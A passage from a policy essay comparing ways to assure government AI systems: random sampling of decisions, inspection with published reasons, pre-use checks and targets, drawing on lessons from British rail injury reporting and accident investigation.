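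*Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, estimated that 500 to 600 injuries had gone unreported over five years. That was roughly two in every five injuries in the two divisions concerned. Most of the omissions were deliberate. Some workers were afraid to report, some managers offered incentives not to, and some contractors had unwritten policies against it. The reviewers found no evidence that directors had tried to manipulate the figures or that bonuses were a significant cause.

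They concluded that numerical targets can work where people treat a bad result as a chance to learn, but that Network Rail's culture had made its targets harmful. According to Rail UK, reporting returned to more normal levels after the company changed its guidance.

A government can avoid relying on reports by having outsiders recheck a random sample of decisions. Suppose a tax system gets 1% of decisions wrong. In a sample of 2,000, reviewers would find 20 errors on average, and usually between 11 and 29. That is precise enough to notice if the error rate doubles. At half an hour per decision, the review would take 1,000 hours, or about 7 staff-months, which is slightly more than one pre-launch check takes.

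Sampling is much less useful for detecting rare, serious harms. If a system seriously harms 100 people per million decisions, reviewers would have to recheck 10,000 decisions to expect to find one case. The ministry could also artificially lower its harm rate by changing what it counts as a decision. If it counted each of ten automated steps in a benefit claim as a separate decision, the rate would fall by 90% even though the system made just as many mistakes.

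### Inspection without a number

A government could also rely on inspectors who publish their findings instead of setting a target for assurance. Britain's railways again provide the precedent. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it does not regulate the railway or run trains. The regulator then reports publicly on what companies did in response. ORR (2021), for example, explains how Network Rail reviewed its scheduled maintenance tasks after one recommendation and how much of the work remained.

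If this approach were applied to AI, an inspector might find that a benefits system wrongly delays claims from people with two surnames, and recommend a correction. The agency would have to publish within six months what it had changed or why it had refused, but there would be no quota that anyone could meet by rushing.

RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) says that the railway has become safer "by virtually all significant measures" in the 20 years since the investigation branch began work. The branch is part of the system it is describing, and new trains and signals presumably helped as well. But the regulator's discovery of the missing injuries is good evidence for independent inspection, because it exposed a false number that the company's own directors had believed.

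Inspection has weaknesses too. An agency can publish a vague reply, an inspector can grow too friendly with the people they inspect, and a minister can cut the inspectorate's budget without missing any target. Inspection also needs experienced staff, so it doesn't solve the shortage of assessors. But a government with only a handful of assessors can have them concentrate on the worst cases instead of signing off every system.

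### Which design suits which use

For office tools such as meeting summaries, none of this is worth spending much money on. Officials can count how many people use them and rely on basic privacy and security rules.

Systems that help decide who gets benefits, jobs or medical treatment should have to pass checks before use. Their faults are harmful and often hard to see, and testers can look for them by running the systems on past cases. Approval should expire after a year or two, or when the system or the law changes. Reviewing a sample of live decisions would then show whether the checks had worked.

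An outcome target is best for systems that make large numbers of similar decisions with a clear right answer, such as checking tax returns or paying invoices. Such a target needs independent sampling from the start. Inspection with published reasons is safer than a target based on any rate for uses where failures are rare but grave, or where people disagree about what counts as an error, such as police use of facial recognition.

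Capacity ratios suit regulators and safety institutes, whose work covers many systems and whose staff take years to train. Capacity ratios are also a sensible first target for a government that wants to introduce a gate later, as the EU's delay suggests.

A gate would be impractical for a national adoption rate like Canada's 60% of firms, because a statistics office can't inspect every firm's AI systems. A paired target would fit better. The office could keep its simple question about use and ask firms with high-risk systems whether an outsider had tested those systems, and when. If Canada's planned certification scheme proves rigorous, the office could also ask whether the product was certified, which would spare small firms from paying for their own tests.
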